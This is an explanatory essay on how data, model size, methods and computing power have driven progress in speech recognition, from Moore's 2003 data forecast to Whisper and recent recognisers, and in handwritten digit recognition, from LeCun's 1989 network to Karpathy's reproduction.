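All three inputs are weak. The figure for babies leaves out speech that they overhear. Hart and Risley recorded each family for only one hour a month, and the families differed a great deal. Children of professional parents heard 11 million words a year (about 1,500 hours), while children on welfare heard 3 million (about 400 hours). For adults, Moore had no published measurements of conversation and called his estimate "very rough indeed". In 2001, his *There's No Data Like More Data* had used 29 minutes a day for babies and 1,500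 hours a year for adults, which gave 100,000 hours by age seventy. The lifetime estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but this matters less because the estimates for machines are no firmer.

### Extending Lamel's line

To estimate how much speech a machine needs, Moore used experiments by Lori Lamel and her colleagues in France, who had trained recognisers of broadcast news on different amounts of speech. In their 2000 experiments, one recogniser transcribed broadcasts, and the team trained a new one on its uncorrected transcripts. The word error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of speech to 25.2% with 17, 24.3% with 28, 22.4% with 76 and 21.0% with 140.

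Moore noticed that these points lie close to a straight line if the hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. From 8 to 140 hours is 1.24 tenfold increases, and the error rate fell by 5.4 percentage points, or about 4.3 points for each. With *h* as the number of hours, the line is

$$\text{WER} = 26.4 - 4.34\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{h}{8}\right)$$

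Moore's line gives an error rate of 13% at 10,000 hours, the amount of speech a ten-year-old has heard, and 8% at 150,000 hours, a full lifetime's worth. It reaches zero at nearly 10 million hours. For a second set of results, the team had discarded automatic transcripts that disagreed with the closed captions. The line for that set has almost the same slope but starts lower, and reaches zero at 3 million hours.

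*Unsupervised acoustic model training* (Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, 2002) extended the experiments. Its results with human transcripts show how much such a forecast depends on the choice of points.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Fall per tenfold increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | |
| 1 | 33.3% | 28 points |
| 33 | 20.7% | 8.3 points |
| 67 | 19.1% | 5.2 points |
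| 123 | 18.0% | 4.2 points |

A line through the first and last points reaches zero at about 3,000 hours, which is what a child has heard by the age of four or so. A line through the last three points reaches zero at about 800,000 hours, and a line through only the last two reaches it at 2.5 million. Moore gave a range of 600,000 to 800,000 hours for the 2002 experiments, which suggests that he extended the later, flatter part of the curves. That was the better choice, but the curves were still flattening where the measurements stopped. In a 2013 talk recorded by SuperLectures, Lamel emphasised that the curve starts to flatten at 50 to 100 hours, and said that beyond that nobody would want to spend much on more data of the same kind.

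### Why the line cannot reach zero

A straight line on a logarithmic scale implies that every doubling of the data removes the same number of percentage points from the error rate, here 1.3. That means correcting one error in twenty when the error rate is 26%, but about two in three when it is 2%, even though the errors left by then are presumably the hardest. One more doubling would make the error rate negative, which is impossible.

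A power law, in which each doubling of speech removes the same fraction of the errors, avoids this problem. In one drawn through Lamel's results at 8 and 140 hours, each tenfold increase in speech removes 17% of the errors. Both this curve and the straight line pass within half a percentage point of the other three measurements, so the data don't show which is right. But at 10 million hours the straight line has reached zero, while the power law still gives an error rate of 8.6%.

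Zero was also the wrong target, since people make mistakes too. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best of three professional transcribers got 3.6% of words wrong on one set of news broadcasts and 2.8% on another. Moore's line reaches 3% at about 2 million hours, a fifth of what it takes to reach zero, while the power law reaches 3% at about 5 trillion hours. Neither number is credible, because Lamel's experiments covered less than a factor of 20 in that series and both forecasts extend them by a factor of more than 10,000.

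Moore's comparison also counted only recorded speech. The recognisers had a separate language model trained on written text, and the 2002 experiments varied its size. With 135 hours of automatically transcribed speech, the error rate was 23.4% with a language model trained on more than a billion words, and 37.4% with one trained on 1.8 million. At Moore's rate of 14 million words a year for adults, a billion words would take about 70 years to hear. The better system was therefore trained on less speech than a two-year-old has heard, but on text containing about as many words as a person hears in a lifetime.

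### Moore's conclusion

Moore concluded that recognisers would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, or about 4 to 70 times the 150,000 hours that a person hears in eighty years. In 2001, when his estimate of what people hear was lower, the upper figure was 100 lifetimes. The machines would need 60 to 1,000 times as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard.

He argued that researchers needed methods that changed the slope of the line by getting more out of each recording, not that someone should collect all that speech. The 2001 version more bluntly suggested that the field might be "squandering its data resources".

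In *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System*, Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues (2005) reported cutting errors by about 22% in a year. The largest gain came from adding training speech drawn from thousands of hours of existing broadcasts. By 2019, Thomas and colleagues at IBM had replaced the Gaussian mixtures of earlier systems with neural networks, which they trained on about 1,300 hours of news. Their error rates were 6.5% and 5.9%, about twice those of the best human transcriber.

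Moore's line predicts an error rate of about 17% with 1,300 hours of speech, and roughly 400,000 hours to reach 6%. The more favourable line through Lamel's last three results with human transcripts predicts about 40,000 hours to reach 6%. The new system therefore needed between a thirtieth and a three-hundredth of the speech that the old trend implied. This is only a rough measure of how much the methods helped, because the test broadcasts differed and IBM's language models were also better. But a factor of 30 is too large for an easier test alone to explain.

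### Whisper and the listeners

OpenAI collected speech on the scale that Moore had calculated. *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models* reports that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled audio. That is 4.5 lifetimes by Moore's estimate. OpenAI trained a later version, Whisper large-v3, on more than 500 years of continuous sound, or at least 4.4 million hours (29 lifetimes).

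Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native listeners of British English with Whisper and with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from Meta. Wav2vec 2.0 had learned from 960 hours of speech, about as much as a two-year-old has heard. Listeners and machines transcribed sentences played against pub noise or a steady hiss with the same mix of frequencies as speech. The researchers varied the loudness of the noise and recorded the speakers with and without a cotton face mask. The sentences had no context, and earlier words gave little clue to later ones.

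The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that people did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the standard version of Whisper. Whisper large-v3 beat people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. Listeners who missed something tended to write down a fragment of the sentence, whereas Whisper often completed it with words that nobody had said. The second kind of mistake is worse for someone relying on the transcript, but word error rate does not measure this difference.

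Machines come close to people in other tests of English in noise, though results differ on which does better. Researchers at Stanford compared recognisers and listeners on QuickSIN, a hearing test in which people repeat sentences heard through babble. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* summarises the recognisers' results as "anywhere from normal to mildly impaired". These systems had learned from millions of hours of speech.

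De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, had 20 listeners transcribe short recordings, which they could pause and replay. In noise, the listeners got 85.6% of words right, a version of Whisper large-v3 got 94.1%, and Nvidia's Parakeet got 95.0%. Two recognisers trained without large amounts of noisy speech got 58.2% and 70.2%. The listeners were not especially accurate, since they got 4.9% of words wrong even without noise. In one of Lippmann's sources, native listeners got 2.6% wrong on newspaper sentences and non-native listeners 7.4%. Still, Whisper and Parakeet's lead of about nine points in noise is hard to explain by inattentive listeners alone.

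Parakeet was trained on about 120,000 hours of English, which by Moore's count is as much speech as a person has heard by their early sixties. So a machine can understand speech in noise at least as well as ordinary listeners after training on less than a lifetime of speech, though Parakeet's training data is still 12 times what a ten-year-old has heard.

### Where people still hear better

People have the advantage over machines in harder listening conditions. Audiologists measure hearing in noise by finding the speech-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), at which a listener gets half the words right. At 0 dB speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper this way in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*. In the German test, which used rooms with echoes,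 Whisper needed speech at least 5.9 dB stronger relative to the noise than human listeners did, which is about four times the power.

In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people generally did better than Whisper and Google's recogniser on a small test set of speech over the kind of voice link that emergency services use. Overlapping voices are harder still. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), listeners could repeat what one speaker had said while others talked, but a recogniser mostly produced gibberish or mixed the speakers together. It also got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise, far worse than Whisper or Parakeet did in the other tests. Some of the human results come from only nine volunteers, so the comparison is better evidence that the recogniser has trouble separating voices than of how large that weakness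 is.

Results in other languages give a cleaner hint about data, because the same Whisper model uses the same method and amount of computation for all of them. Hoffner and colleagues found that the largest version performed like a mildly hearing-impaired listener in American English, but 4.9 dB worse in German. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested Whisper and 20 ordinary listeners in Arabic, which makes up only a small share of the training speech, against the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. When the speech was 10 dB louder than the noise, Whisper got 94% of words right and the listeners 95%. When it was 10 dB quieter, the scores were 55% and 60%, while ten blind listeners still got 85%. The difference between Whisper and the ordinary listeners was not statistically significant. The paper's separate error rates for commands and questions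 do not average out to its overall rates, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

The pattern would fit a shortage of data for the less common languages, but Arabic spelling and dialects make transcription harder however much data there is. Machines do not always do worse than people in languages other than English. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) found that recognisers were about as good as Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers, and better in some cases.

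### Did the forecast succeed?

Moore forecast a need for 4 to 70 lifetimes of speech, and OpenAI used 4.5 and then at least 29 to build systems that roughly match human listeners. The agreement is largely a coincidence. Moore calculated how much speech the recognisers of 2003 would need to transcribe English news broadcasts without errors. Whisper uses a different method, covers many languages and kinds of recording, and still makes errors.

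Four lifetimes of speech were also not necessary, since Parakeet needed less than one. Microsoft's system matched human transcribers on telephone calls in 2016 with about 2,000 hours of speech, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. That system had a much narrower job than Whisper, which suggests that Whisper needed much of its extra speech to handle variety. Moore's actual forecast was about the methods of his time, and nobody has tested it by training a recogniser from that period on millions of hours. Lamel's curve was flattening, so such a recogniser would probably have fallen short even with that much speech.

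His advice has held up better than his numbers. Lamel's recognisers made 17 to 22% fewer errors with every tenfold increase in speech, whereas Baidu's Deep Speech 2 made about 40% fewer. At Lamel's rates, halving the errors takes between 600 and 5,000 times as much speech, compared with a little over 20 times at Baidu's rate. The two teams used different tests, and only controlled experiments can show how much of the difference comes from the method.

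Better methods, which Moore expected to reduce the demand for recordings, also made it worthwhile to collect far more, because a company could now expect a visible improvement from ten times as much speech. Children still learn from much less speech, helped by what they see and do while people talk to them.

The recordings would have been of little use in 2003 in any case. At 50 frames per second, 680,000 hours make about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> frames. With the usual six operations per parameter for each frame, a single pass through them takes Whisper's 0.63-billion-parameter encoder

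$$6 \times 6.3 \times 10^{8} \times 1.2 \times 10^{11} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 would have needed about five years for that, not counting the decoder. Someone who had collected Whisper's training data at the time of Moore's study would have lacked both a method that could use it well and a computer that could run the method.

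## What more data and larger models each add to speech recognition now

When OpenAI built Whisper, it increased the data, model size and computing power together, so nobody can tell from the result how much the extra recordings contributed. In *OWLS* (2025), Chen, Tian and colleagues separated these factors by training 13 speech recognisers of the same design on public recordings. The models range from 250 million to 18 billion parameters, and the largest set of recordings holds 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages.

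### One input at a time

The team ran two series of experiments. In the first, they trained seven models of different sizes on the same 180,000 hours of speech. In the second, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on each of six collections, ranging from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. The thirteenth model combined the largest size with the largest collection.

Every model trained for 675,000 steps on 256 recordings at a time, each padded to 30 seconds. That comes to

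$$675{,}000 \times 256 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 1.44 \text{ million hours}$$

of sound, or up to 128 passes through the smallest collection and 4 through the largest. The data series therefore holds compute fixed, and a model with more data simply hears each recording less often. The size series does not hold compute fixed. For the same number of steps, a model with 9 billion parameters needs 36 times as much arithmetic as one with 0.25 billion, so its results show the effect of size and training compute together.

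### What larger models learn

The average word error rate on six collections of English speech fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the model grew from 0.25 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each doubling in size removed about 16% of the errors up to 2 billion parameters, but only about 5% from 2 billion to 9 billion.

Larger models also helped with languages that have little training speech. On the 50 languages with the least data, each with under 35 hours of it, the average error rate fell from 59% to 45% as models grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters, or about 8% fewer errors per doubling in size. That is still too many errors for most uses. For some languages, the error rate counts wrong characters instead of wrong words.

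Larger models were mainly better at choosing the right characters in Japanese and Chinese, where several written forms can share one pronunciation. The Japanese word *hashi* (bridge), for example, can be written in any of three scripts. When Chen and colleagues converted the transcripts to a single phonetic spelling, they found that small models already recognized the sounds well. In Taiwanese Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 50% with the smallest model to 19% with the largest.

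When Chen and colleagues gave four models roughly equal run-time compute, the smaller ones could keep more candidate transcripts during beam search, but this did not make up for the smallest model's size. On difficult audiobook recordings, the smallest model kept ten candidates and got 8.3% of words wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model kept two and the 9-billion-parameter model kept one, and both got 4.5% wrong.

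### More of the same speech, or speech from somewhere else

The number of training hours explained only about half the variation in error between languages. The largest model trained on 180,000 hours had an error rate of 18% in Swahili (13 hours of training data), 65% in Greek (24 hours) and 72% in Arabic (75 hours). Spelling accounts for some of this variation. Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they are pronounced, often need less data than English or French to reach a low error rate. Error also depends on how closely the training recordings resemble the test recordings.

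Within a single language, model size explained about 95% of the variation. This does not show that size matters more than data, because that figure comes from increasing only model size, while the figure for hours of data comes from comparing languages that differ in many other ways.

The data series is a fairer test. Results for Korean, Polish and Dutch barely improved when the collection grew from 22,500 to 180,000 hours with the same mix of sources. They improved a lot with the next doubling, which added YODAS, a collection of speech from YouTube. Chen and colleagues concluded that more data soon stops helping unless it is also more varied.

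Korean is weak evidence for this, because YODAS increased the Korean speech from 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000. Dutch is stronger evidence, because an eightfold increase from the old sources did little, whereas YODAS added only 70% more speech and helped a great deal. A larger model might have gained more from the old sources, since the models in the data series had only 1 billion parameters. Translation from English to German even got worse as the data grew, and the team suspected that the model was too small.

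In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety more directly while building a recogniser at Meta for more than 1,600 languages. They trained models of equal size for the same number of steps on different mixtures of sources. The first column below is for a single source that covers all the languages tested but has only a handful of speakers in each. The figures are character error rates, which are usually lower than word error rates because a misspelt word may contain only one wrong letter.

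| Test recordings | Trained on one other source | Trained on all sources except the test's | Trained on all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS (read sentences, 102 languages) | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Common Voice (read by volunteers) | 43.4% | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Audiobooks | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Adding training recordings from other sources removed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors, even though none came from the collection used for the test. The extra sources also added more hours, so variety may not account for all of the improvement. Adding recordings from the test's own source helped about as much again, which is a reason to distrust low error rates when training and test recordings come from the same source.

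### English, scarce languages and one hour of Japanese

In OWLS, model size clearly limited English speech recognition below about 2 billion parameters when the training data was the first 180,000 hours of speech, 73,000 of them in English. Above that size, neither more data nor a larger model helped much on easy material. Adding the YODAS data doubled the amount of English speech, but the 18-billion-parameter model's error rate on clean audiobooks stayed at 2.0%.

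When there is much less English speech to train on, data is the limit. *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) describes small recognisers trained on audiobooks. Increasing the training data from 100 to 960 hours cut the error rate on clean speech from 11.3% to 4.6%, or about 24% fewer errors per doubling of data. Making the network 2.7 times as wide, which gives it roughly seven times as many parameters, then lowered the rate to 3.4%, or about 10% fewer errors per doubling of parameters.

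For languages with little data, the best direct comparison comes from songs in Jamaican Patois. In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on up to 40 hours of transcribed music, giving every model the same number of training steps.

| Whisper model | Word error rate, 20 hours | Word error rate, 40 hours | Errors removed by doubling the data |
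|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 79% | 70% | 11% |
| Base | 69% | 58% | 16% |
| Small | 51% | 41% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 25% |

Madden and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{WER} = 158\,M^{-0.255}D^{-0.269}$$

where *M* is the number of parameters and *D* the hours of music. According to this formula, doubling the model removes 16% of the errors and doubling the data 17%, so the two inputs are almost equally valuable. But it assumes that extra data helps every model by the same proportion, and the last column of the table contradicts this.

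The tiny model was limited mainly by its size, and the medium model by the amount of data. Moving from tiny to base, which is about twice as large, removed 13 to 17% of the errors, while doubling the tiny model's training music removed 11%. For the medium model, doubling the music removed 25%, compared with 14 to 17% for each doubling of size between small and medium. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where larger models gained more from extra data. The exact percentages for music are uncertain because the whole collection is under 43 hours long, which left little for testing.

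Most of the OWLS gains on scarce languages came from models larger than any in the Patois experiment, and size was already adding less there. So when a language has under 35 hours of transcribed speech and the model has a billion parameters or more, the amount of transcribed speech is probably the main limit, though a larger model still helps.

Data comes much closer to being a strict bottleneck in translating Japanese speech into English text. The team scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to German, the score rose from 16.6 to 28.9 as the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Four of the five language pairs with English as the target also improved steadily with model size. Japanese to English barely improved, and the training data contained only one hour of speech for it.

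The models had 18,900 hours of transcribed Japanese speech and 73,000 of English, which was plenty for learning to recognise both languages, but they had few examples that connected the two. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of adding more Japanese translations, but the contrast with the other language pairs makes this shortage the most likely cause.

Something similar happened in Afrikaans, which had 5.5 hours of transcribed speech. The error rate was 96% with 1 billion parameters, 152% with 9 billion and 92% with 18 billion. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

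### Learning from audio without transcripts

A language with a few hours of transcribed speech may have thousands of hours of untranscribed recordings. Keren and colleagues used 4.3 million hours of such audio to train the encoder, the part that processes the sound. Their training method, wav2vec 2.0, hides short stretches of a recording and makes the model pick out the missing piece from the sound around it. The loss for each hidden piece is

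$$-\log \frac{e^{s(c,\,q)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s(c,\,q')}}$$

where *c* is the model's prediction, *q* the true piece, and *s* a measure of similarity. The sum covers the true piece and 100 wrong ones from the same recording. A model that found all 101 equally likely would have a loss of about 4.6. To do better it has to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and that knowledge is useful later, when it learns from transcripts how people write those sounds.

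This replaces some of the typists' work with computing. The largest encoder, with 6.5 billion parameters, processed 17.6 million hours of audio in this first stage, or about four passes through the collection. A simple version of the recogniser then processed about 840,000 hours of transcribed audio. About 95% of the training compute therefore went into audio that nobody had transcribed for the purpose.

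The finished recogniser still depended on transcripts.

| Transcribed speech per language | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 |

For many of these languages, the test used only clean recordings of a few speakers, so the figures would be higher for everyday speech. The average was 22.6% for the new languages in which the team collected more natural speech.

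The team withheld all transcripts for 32 languages from training. A simple recogniser got 26.3% of characters wrong in these languages, while a version given ten transcribed examples with each recording got 14.4% wrong. The 32 included German, whose spelling is easier to guess for a model that knows other European languages. Still, ten examples would have been useless to a recogniser with no other training.

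The benefit of untranscribed audio probably also levels off. Google's Universal Speech Model, which has a 2-billion-parameter encoder, was trained on about 12 million hours of it and got 6.9% of characters wrong on FLEURS. Meta's recogniser, trained on about a third as much, got 7.2% wrong with a 1-billion-parameter encoder, 6.7% with 3 billion and 6.2% with 7 billion. These results suggest that with a 2-billion-parameter encoder, Meta's error rate would be about the same as Google's. The companies used different transcripts and designs, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

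Developers can also make better use of the transcripts they have. Keren and colleagues took a small recogniser that covered all the languages and trained it further on 9 hours of Upper Sorbian, a language spoken in eastern Germany. Its character error rate fell from 10.4% to 2.9%, while a far larger general model had a rate of 4.1%. The same training helped little with Eloyi, a Nigerian language with 7.6 hours of data, where the rate fell from 33.5% to 32.5%.

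Developers can also have an existing model transcribe untranscribed recordings and train a new model on the result, as Lamel's team did with news broadcasts in 2000. The new model is trained on more voices and subjects than the old one, and developers can discard doubtful transcripts. But it also learns any mistakes that the old model makes consistently, and the method can't be used for a language that has no usable recogniser.

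Machine labelling now covers hundreds of millions of recordings. In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) collected 1.48 billion recordings and selected 500 million. AI models captioned 94% of the selection. Training on the shorter recordings gave steady gains in matching sounds to descriptions. The captions describe sounds and are not transcripts, so these gains are only weak evidence of how well machine labels work for speech recognition.

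### Borrowing knowledge from text

IBM's recognisers of the 1980s learned from written text which word sequences were likely. Many current ones get the same knowledge from a large language model. In Mu, Shao and colleagues' *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025), an encoder processes the speech, and a small network called a projection converts the result into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then writes the transcript. It has already learned vocabulary, spelling and context from text, so it mainly has to learn from transcribed speech how sounds relate to words.

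A good language model does not make up for a poor encoder. Mu and colleagues used 10,000 hours of Chinese speech to train a recogniser that combines the two. When they trained only the projection, it got 17.8% of characters wrong. Adjusting the language model as well cut this to 11.3%, and then training all the parts together cut it to 10.4%. Training the encoder by itself first and then keeping it fixed gave 8.2% with half the compute. This change in the order of training lowered the error rate more than increasing the speech used in the later stages from 2,000 hours to 10,000, which lowered it from 9.3% to 8.2%.

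The benefit of text is clearer in translation. Keren and colleagues compared their translation system with SeamlessM4T, an earlier Meta system whose decoder had first learned to translate written text. Both had about 2.2 billion parameters and shared much of their speech data. On a familiar kind of recording they were about equal, with BLEU scores of 34.6 and 34.1. On FLEURS, which neither had trained on, the new system scored 19.1 and SeamlessM4T scored 24.0. The new system needed 7.7 billion parameters to reach 23.5. Text might therefore also help with the Japanese pair in OWLS, because written translations between Japanese and English are plentiful.

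Learning language from sound alone takes far more computing than learning it from text. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, trained a 16-billion-parameter model at Apple to continue conversations, using tens of millions of hours of speech and no text. The voices were expressive, but the model could not stay coherent for long. One second of conversation is about four tokens as text and 80 slices of sound in Apple's system, so the same content takes about 20 times as many steps. The team thought further scaling was impractical without text or a better way to represent speech.

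### Error rates in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests speech recognisers on the same English recordings, including meetings, audiobooks and company earnings calls. In March 2026, at least six of the ten most accurate contained a language model trained on text. The table gives the leaderboard's average word error rates for selected systems from that month, except in the first row, which gives an October result reported in InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026).

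| Recogniser | Parameters | Languages | English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | 30 billion (4 billion used at a time) | 40 | 5.3% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 | 1 billion | 6 | 5.5% |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 | 8 billion | 5 | 5.8% |
| Nvidia Parakeet v2 | 0.6 billion | 1 | 6.1% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 24 billion | 8 | 6.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 99 | 7.4% |
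| Meta Omnilingual | 7 billion | 1,676 | 8.1% |

Model size is a poor predictor of accuracy across different companies' models, because their data and methods differ as well. Covering more languages can reduce accuracy. When Nvidia extended Parakeet from English to 25 languages without enlarging it, its English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. Nemotron gets 2.8% of words wrong on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, about half its rate on the leaderboard. Google's latest recogniser got 2.6% wrong on that index in August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026). In September the Chinese company StepFun took first place with 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text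 spot* (2026).

Progress in other languages has been fast too. Microsoft released a recogniser for 65 languages on 3 December, and DoNews' *微软发布MAI Transcribe 2.5语音识别模型* gives its average word error rate on FLEURS as 4.5%. The largest OWLS model trained on 180,000 hours got 7.7% on the English part of that test, though the two teams may have scored transcripts differently.

Along with Nemotron, Nvidia released a public collection of 844,000 hours of speech. It contains 31% more speech than the previous version but covers nearly twice as many languages, 48 instead of 25. If the OWLS results hold here, recognition of the new languages will improve more than English recognition would have with the same number of added hours.

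## Handwriting recognition: old experiments rerun with new resources

Handwriting recognition allows something close to a controlled test of what limited early AI. In the late 1980s, a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. The experiment was small enough that a laptop can now repeat it in under two minutes, which makes it easy to change one factor and see how much the result improves.

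### The 1989 digit reader

The network in LeCun, Boser and colleagues' *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) read digits from zip codes on American mail. The team trained it on 7,291 digits, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on another 2,007. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 parameters. Its early layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small feature detectors across the image. A detector for a short horizontal stroke, for example, used the same parameters at every position, so the network had far fewer parameters to learn than one with a separate parameter for every connection.

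Training took three days on a Sun workstation and made 23 passes through the digits. The workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, a tenth of the speed at which Moravec thought trainable readers became practical. The network misread 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits, so it had nearly memorised its examples.

A companion paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues' *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, describes a version with about a quarter as many parameters. This smaller network misread 3.4% of a test set that also included printed digits, or about 4.6% of the handwritten ones. Shrinking the network did no harm, so its size was probably not what limited accuracy with so few examples. The trained network was also fast enough in use, classifying more than 30 digits per second on a signal-processing board.

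Poor data caused most of the errors. About half came from digits that software had separated badly from the rest of the postcode, and another quarter from wrong labels.

### Karpathy's reproduction

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader. The original digits seem to have disappeared, so he took the same number of digits from MNIST, a later collection of 70,000, and shrank them to the original size. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original. The copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, which is a reasonable match given that the digits were different.

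The faster machine did not make the old design more accurate. Karpathy found that training the network for more passes barely helped. He then kept the 7,291 images and the size of the network fixed and added later methods one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes | Test digits misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 design) | 23 | 82 | 4.1% |
| A loss based on the probability given to the correct digit | 23 | 87 | 4.4% |
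| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | 23 | 72 | 3.6% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and a simpler type of unit | 80 | 32 | 1.6% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot rely too much on any one unit. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors. They also made training take nearly four times as long, which would have been almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy judged each change by the network's score on the test digits, so the gain on new digits might be slightly smaller.

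He also tried adding data. With 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the 1989 design misread 54 test digits, a third fewer, which is a 14% reduction per doubling of the data. With the later methods, the same increase cut errors from 32 to 24, or about 10% per doubling, although a difference of eight digits could partly be luck.

Karpathy expected that further progress would require a larger network, but he did not train one. The Bell Laboratories team had already tried larger networks on MNIST's 60,000 training digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports test error rates of 1.7% for a network with 2,600 parameters, 1.1% for one with 17,000 and 0.95% for LeNet-5, which had 60,000. The two larger networks also received sharper images, so size may not explain the whole gain, but a larger network was useful once there was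 enough data to train it.

### What was short in 1989

On Karpathy's digits, extra computing power alone made almost no difference, seven times as much data removed a third of the errors, and better methods removed 60%. Method therefore looks like the main limit, although the Bell Laboratories team could not easily have used the extra data or the better methods at the time.

Using more data would have required much more training. Karpathy's run with 50,000 digits made 100 passes, so the network saw 5 million images instead of 168,000. That is 30 times as much work, or about three months on the original workstation. The team recalled similar limits in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, where LeCun, Jackel and colleagues wrote that they were soon "starved for training data". Five years earlier, they wrote, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several months of training and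 more data than existed, so nobody had considered it.

Slow machines also made better methods hard to find. If a researcher needed 100 trials to discover which changes help, the trials would take two and a half hours at 90 seconds each, ten months at three days each, and more than three years at 12 days each. Karpathy needed few trials because other researchers had spent decades finding out what works. Dropout dates from 2012, and the original version of AdamW from 2014. In a talk called *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) described the history of neural networks as "inextricable from hardware".

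Computing power does not explain every delay. The largest single gain in Karpathy's series came from the simple idea of shifting the images. The Bell Laboratories team was distorting its training digits by the mid-1990s, and it could have tried this in 1989 if it had been willing to wait about a week for each run.

The 60% figure probably also overstates what the later methods would have achieved on the original postcodes. Badly cut and mislabelled digits caused three quarters of the errors there, and better training can't do much about a wrong label in the test set. Cutting out the digits more carefully might have helped more on that test than any of Karpathy's changes.

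### Distorted digits and a plain network

Convolutional networks got the best results on MNIST in the 1990s. Plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, did worse. The best plain network LeCun and colleagues tested on the standard images in 1998 had an error rate of 2.95%, or 2.45% when they added distorted copies of the training digits.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues went back to plain networks and made them much bigger. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million parameters. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, which beat the previous record of 0.39%. The Bell Laboratories team had estimated human error at 0.2%.

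Before each pass, the program distorted all 60,000 training digits afresh. It rotated, stretched and slanted them, and warped them to imitate small uncontrolled movements of the hand. The network was rarely trained on the same image twice, so it could not just memorise the images. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics processor. An ordinary processor was about 40 times slower and would have needed more than six months. A 1990s processor was at least 20 times slower than that and would have needed about ten years.

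The results of Cireşan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms. Their smallest network had 1.34 million parameters, about 1.4 times as many as the plain network of 1998, but its error rate was 0.49%, a fifth of the 1998 network's. Making the network nine times as large lowered the rate to 0.35%. Most of the improvement since 1998 therefore came from something other than network size.

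Much longer training was one likely cause. The team reported more than 10<sup>15</sup> parameter updates per network. For the largest, that means at least

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.21 \times 10^{7} \times 60{,}000} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ passes}$$

compared with 20 in the 1998 experiments with LeNet-5. The other likely cause was a better method of distortion. The warping came from a 2003 study by Patrice Simard and colleagues, whose convolutional network had already reached 0.40% with it. Graphics processors made it possible to do without the convolutional design, but the warping was still a human idea.

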